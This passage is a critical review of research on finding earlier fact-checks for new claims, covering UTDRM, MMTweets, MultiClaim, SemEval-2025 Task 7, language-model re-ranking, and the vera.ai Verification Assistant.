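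Swapping places, people and organisations together raised the average MRR on political claims from 0.505 to 0.524, but lowered it on Twitter from 0.934 to 0.926. The authors suggest that the method helps only where a dataset contains retold stories, but they do not count such stories in either group. T5's claims alone, without swapping, reached 0.518 on the political sets, so I would not give much weight to a gain of two points.

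A more basic difficulty is that the truth of a claim often depends on the names in it. The paper's examples include three debunked claims about an official inquiry into the death of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput: that his father had demanded one, that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had ordered one, and that the minister Amit Shah had ordered one. Evidence that Modi did not order an inquiry does not show whether Shah did. Entity inoculation trains a model to match claims despite such differences, but in the MMTweets work the group treated the same kind of match, to a fact-check about crocodiles in the wrong city, as a weakness of the search.

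Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user wants. The video said to show Patna was from Gujarat, and the one said to show Aligarh was from Madhya Pradesh, so a fact-checker with a new crocodile video has good reason to look for older footage. The earlier debunks are useful leads for that search, although they don't prove anything about the new video.

It might be better to treat finding the same claim and finding the same story as separate searches. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*. They note that "narrative retrieval" in Singh's work means matching individual claims, whereas they use the term for finding texts that share a core message, such as the idea that carbon dioxide is just plant food.

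Other researchers have measured how much changed names hurt an ordinary search. For *When Claims Evolve* (2025), Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace names in the CheckThat! 2022 tweets. The MPNet model that UTDRM starts from lost 3.1 points of MAP when one name changed and 9.8 when all of them did. A much larger embedding model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, lost only 1.1 points when all the names changed, so a bigger model may provide much of this robustness without inoculation. But every edit had to leave the original fact-check applicable, as when a "Harvard study" becomes an "Oxford study". The experiment therefore measures the benefit of ignoring names but not the harm, which would require test claims in which a new name makes the old fact-check wrong.

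In the thesis, Singh suggests swapping in names that are currently in the news instead of random ones. That would make the imitations more realistic but would not remove the difficulty.

### Other languages

All seven test sets are in English, so the results do not show whether UTDRM works across languages, which is the problem the group set out to solve. The authors expect it to work with multilingual models, but the 2024 thesis still lists this as future work. Adapting it would require a multilingual model in place of MPNet and imitations in languages other than the fact-check's own. ChatGPT could write those directly, which might finally give it an advantage over T5.

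Machine translation seems to be a poor way to produce training data. In the MMTweets experiments, Singh and colleagues translated the claims in older English and Arabic datasets into the four MMTweets languages and trained on all of them together. The results got worse, which they attribute to noisy translations.

Evidence from a related task, judging whether a claim is true, is more encouraging. *Beyond Translation* (2025) describes a system that generates claims in several languages from Wikipedia to train models for this task. The synthetic claims improved results on every dataset tested, with the largest gains where real training data was scarce. However, judging a claim is a different task from finding its debunk. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) uses a version of MultiClaim with 283 language combinations, which could be used to test UTDRM directly.

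## Claim search in the tools built by WeVerify and vera.ai

Journalists can look for earlier fact-checks with a browser extension that Bontcheva's group helps to build. But partner organisations supply its searches, and neither MMTweets nor UTDRM appears in the main descriptions of the tool.

### Three projects and one extension

The extension, the Verification Plugin, came out in July 2017 as part of InVID (2016–2018), a European Union project that helped fact-checkers verify videos and images. WeVerify (2018–2021) added the Verification Assistant, which guides users to suitable tools, and a connection to the Database of Known Fakes, a searchable collection of claims that fact-checkers have reviewed. The next project, vera.ai (September 2022 to September 2025), mainly added AI tools, such as detectors for synthetic images. EU DisinfoLab, a member of the vera.ai consortium, names Bontcheva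 as the project's scientific director.

*AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025), vera.ai's final report on its tools, describes the partners' roles. The news agency AFP maintains the plugin, Sheffield develops the Assistant, and the software company Ontotext runs the database. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia supplied a separate search for previous fact-checks. Fact-checkers and researchers told the project that they needed, among other things, a comprehensive database of fact-checks and a way to detect "zombie stories", false stories that keep coming back. Sheffield's 2021 study had recommended similar measures.

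The research papers had partly different funders. WeVerify and SoBigData++, a European infrastructure project for data research, funded the 2021 study. SoBigData++ and UK Research and Innovation funded UTDRM. Both also funded MMTweets, along with EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of a European network against disinformation.

### What a journalist gets

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, including Bontcheva, 2026) describes the current Assistant. A journalist enters the address of an article or social media post, and the program extracts the page's text, images, videos and links. It then sends them to several services at once, including two that search for earlier fact-checks.

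The Database of Known Fakes receives only the first 100 characters of the text, to imitate a title and avoid distant matches. The Assistant shows matches that score above 40, with a link to the debunk. The database also has an image search, which checks whether a picture on the page resembles one from an earlier debunk. The other service, Fact Check Semantic Search, compares a larger part of the text with several collections of fact-checks. AFP added it to the plugin in April 2024.

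One hundred characters is fewer than 20 words in English. If a post makes its false claim after a greeting and a complaint about the government, the database search may never receive the claim. The semantic search should do better with such posts, but Milner and colleagues give no accuracy figures for either service. They also give no error rates for the cut-off of 40, the kind of threshold that the MMTweets experiments lacked.

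KInIT's *Fact-Check Retrieval Using Text Embedding Models* lists three requirements that ordinary search engines do not meet well: the search should cover only reliable fact-checkers, work across languages, and combine text with pictures. The Assistant has some support for all three. However, Milner and colleagues say only that the database's text service is multilingual, so it is unclear how well the service would match a Hindi post to an English debunk.

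In August 2025 the database held about 190,500 claims, roughly six times as many as the MMTweets collection, and its sources include the four that supplied MMTweets. According to Teyssou and colleagues, it covers more than 70% of the organisations approved by the International Fact-Checking Network and almost 80% of the EU's 24 official languages. AFP contributed 41,753 claims, more than any other source. For some organisations, which account for about 24,000 claims, the database has no links to the posts that made the claims or to the evidence against them, because the team collected these claims through a Google service that does not provide those links.

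Fact-checkers can also search the database on its own website, which EBU's *veraAI Tutorial 1* (2025) introduces with the question "Has this claim already been verified?" Tagarev (2025) writes in *Database of Known Fakes* that the database is meant for exploring how content recurs across languages and countries, as well as for speeding up verification. The site groups similar claims in different languages and puts each group on a timeline. A fact-checker could use such a group to follow a story like the alkaline diet from one country to the next, which the 2021 researchers had to reconstruct with their own software.

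### Whose models the search uses

Milner and colleagues do not mention MMTweets or UTDRM, or cite any of Singh's papers. They link to KInIT for the semantic search. Teyssou and colleagues also credit KInIT with the search for previous fact-checks, and they do not mention either Sheffield method in their chapters on the plugin and the Assistant. In the 2024 thesis, Singh recommends that fact-checkers adopt a cross-lingual search tool, but this does not show that one was in use.

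Nothing in these accounts indicates that the plugin uses a Sheffield retrieval model. The research may have helped indirectly. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a vera.ai report on cross-lingual near-duplicate search, a closely related task, and the group could have contributed ideas or data without anyone naming MMTweets or UTDRM. Even so, the scores in the MMTweets and UTDRM papers can't be taken as the accuracy of the tool that journalists have.

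The semantic search more likely uses KInIT's models. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025) reports that KInIT's own search site, Fact-Check Finder, uses models trained on the institute's MultiClaim dataset. The plugin may use the same models, but this is a guess.

### How many people use it

The plugin had more than 53,000 users when vera.ai was being planned, according to CORDIS's *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions*. Milner and colleagues report more than 140,000, and DW's *Completing vera.ai* reports more than 160,000 a week in early 2026. These figures include people who use the plugin only to magnify a photo or extract frames from a video.

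Requests to the Assistant are a better guide to the use of claim search. Users submitted 18,106 requests from the Assistant's page in 2025, or about 350 a week. Even if every request came from a different person, that would be fewer than one in 400 of the plugin's weekly users. The number of requests rose during the year, and the count may miss people who reach the Assistant in other ways, but the plugin's popularity is still a poor measure of demand for claim search.

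In 31% of requests, the program also could not extract the page properly, so they failed before any search could begin. Milner and colleagues suggest that some users entered wrong or inaccessible addresses. Teyssou and colleagues add that social media sites often change their code and sometimes block extraction. Users can still check a picture or video by uploading the file. For text, the Assistant displays an error, although a fact-checker could still type the claim into the database's website. A better ranking model would not prevent these failures, so more reliable extraction might improve the tool more than raising MRR by a few more points.

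The main survey covers 72 people at GlobalFact 12, an annual conference of fact-checkers. They rated the Assistant 3.56 out of 5 on average, between "average" and "good". The questionnaire asked about individual features, but the paper reports only the overall score, which also covers features such as detectors for propaganda techniques and machine-generated text. Some respondents came from AFP, which co-develops the plugin, so they may have rated it more generously than outsiders would.

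Sheffield and its partners also watched journalists and fact-checkers verify material with the tool, sometimes using articles they had brought. These sessions mainly tested usability, not accuracy, and led to changes such as pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures. Neither the sessions nor the survey gives a figure for how often someone found a useful earlier fact-check, or how much time it saved.

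### MultiClaim and the SemEval challenge

Other researchers have tested claim retrieval on a much larger scale. In *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiClaim, a dataset of 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27. The KInIT team collected links that fact-checkers had already made, either in the structured data of their articles or through warnings on Facebook and Instagram, instead of hiring people to label pairs. The researchers examined 100 pairs and could confirm the match from the text alone in 87. The other 13 depended on a picture or video.

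They scored systems by success@10, the share of cases in which the right fact-check appears among the top ten results. This is more lenient than MRR because tenth place counts as much as first. On cross-lingual pairs, the best English embedding models scored 0.56 using machine translations, and BM25 scored 0.39 using the same translations. LaBSE, the model behind the MMTweets system, scored 0.22 using the original texts.

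Sheffield had found that LaBSE performed much better than BM25, no doubt partly because Sheffield had given LaBSE extra training. But the MultiClaim translations come from Google Translate, so the KInIT result also strengthens the suspicion that poor translations lowered BM25's performance on Hindi tweets.

MultiClaim has a more serious form of the labelling problem that Sheffield found in its own data. Three of the KInIT researchers read the top ten results of six search methods for 87 posts and found 719 correct pairs, of which the dataset contained only 96. Almost half of the 719 matched a post with a non-English fact-check in a different language from the post, and the original labels include almost no such pairs. Once the researchers counted the new matches, success@10 for the best untrained model rose from 0.70 to 0.93. BM25 on translations rose less, from 0.67 to 0.85, so the missing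 labels had made it look more competitive than it was.

The shared challenge *SemEval-2025 Task 7* used MultiClaim for training and newly collected posts for testing. Thirty-one teams submitted results. PINGAN AI had the best success@10 in both tracks, scoring 0.960 when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 0.859 in the cross-lingual track, but it did not publish a description of its system. BM25 on English translations scored 0.812 and 0.603.

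Among the systems with a published description, the best two in the cross-lingual track took very different approaches:

- RACAI (0.825) trained a multilingual embedding model with 9 billion parameters and searched the original texts in a single step.
- TIFIN India (0.810) translated everything into English, picked 50 candidates with a small embedding model and had a large language model re-order them.

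Translation had a clear advantage over multilingual models in the 2023 experiments, but it had none here. This helps anyone who wants to avoid the cost and errors of translating every post.

The cross-lingual track also includes same-language pairs, which the organisers added so that teams could not gain an advantage by ignoring every fact-check in the language of the post. Going by their table of language combinations, these make up 36% of the test pairs. Of the pairs that do cross languages, 69% match a Hindi post with an English fact-check. A score of 0.859 is therefore good evidence about matching Hindi posts with English fact-checks, but much weaker evidence about matching, say, Turkish posts with Portuguese fact-checks, for which the test set has no pairs.

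### Re-ranking with language models

*Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* tests the two situations separately, using 6,375 pairs in which the languages may differ and 929 in which they always do. No fact-check appears in both the training and test data. The table shows the results for multilingual-e5-large, a mid-sized embedding model. The scores are MRR@10, which is MRR with a score of zero if the right fact-check is not in the top ten.

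| Method | All pairs | Cross-lingual pairs | Cross-lingual pairs without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model alone | 0.748 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Trained with random negatives | 0.762 | 0.442 | 0.481 |
| Trained with similar negatives | 0.777 | 0.495 | 0.527 |
| Untrained, cross-encoder re-ranks | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Untrained, language model re-ranks | 0.804 | 0.614 | 0.580 |

The results support Sheffield's two-stage design for cross-lingual search, where the cross-encoder added 11 points. With all pairs together, the cross-encoder slightly lowered the score. Negative examples that resemble the post also helped, which they did not do in the MMTweets experiments.

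Re-ranking with a large language model gave the best score in every column. In the MMTweets experiments, GPT-3.5 had scored slightly below a cross-encoder trained on the task. Here neither re-ranker was trained on fact-checks, and the language model scored clearly higher, except on pairs without English, where it led by less than two points. With only 118 such pairs, that lead could easily be chance. Starting from a stronger embedding model raised the best cross-lingual score to 0.656.

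Cost is less of an obstacle than the researchers imply. They spent about $50 on each test of language model re-ranking, or roughly a cent for each of the 5,683 posts in the larger set. A fact-checking organisation could afford that for every claim it investigates, but a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day would need a cheaper model to decide which posts to run the search on.

### Filtering and explaining the matches

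A language model can also discard bad matches, which would help with near misses such as the crocodiles in the wrong city. Vykopal and colleagues built a system at KInIT in which an embedding model finds 50 candidates and a language model keeps the directly relevant ones, giving an explanation for each. It then summarises the articles in English and suggests whether the post is true, false or unverifiable.

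The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 posts in ten languages. Mistral Large, the model with the best balance, removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks and 15% of the relevant ones. A simple cut-off on the embedding scores removed 86% of the irrelevant ones and 26% of the relevant ones. With 50 candidates, Mistral Large would still leave a fact-checker about five irrelevant articles to read, which seems manageable. However, success@10 fell from 0.76 to 0.70 because the filter removed some good matches that the embedding model had placed in the top ten.

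These percentages depend on the MultiClaim labels, which miss most valid pairs. Some of the "irrelevant" articles that the filter kept were probably useful, and some that it removed may have been too. As with MMTweets, every test post had at least one matching fact-check, so the experiment does not measure how often the filter would correctly return nothing for a new claim.

The true-or-false suggestions deserve more caution. Mistral Large reached a macro F1 of 0.63 with the retrieved fact-checks and 0.27 without them. Macro F1 gives the three verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Retrieval helps, but 0.63 is too low for a journalist to rely on the verdict without reading the articles. These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

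KInIT put the whole system on a website, with Llama 3.3 as the language model, and asked five journalism students and one academic to try it. Most features averaged between 3.5 and 4 out of 5, and the explanations were among the highest rated. The researchers would have preferred professional fact-checkers but could not recruit any in the time available.
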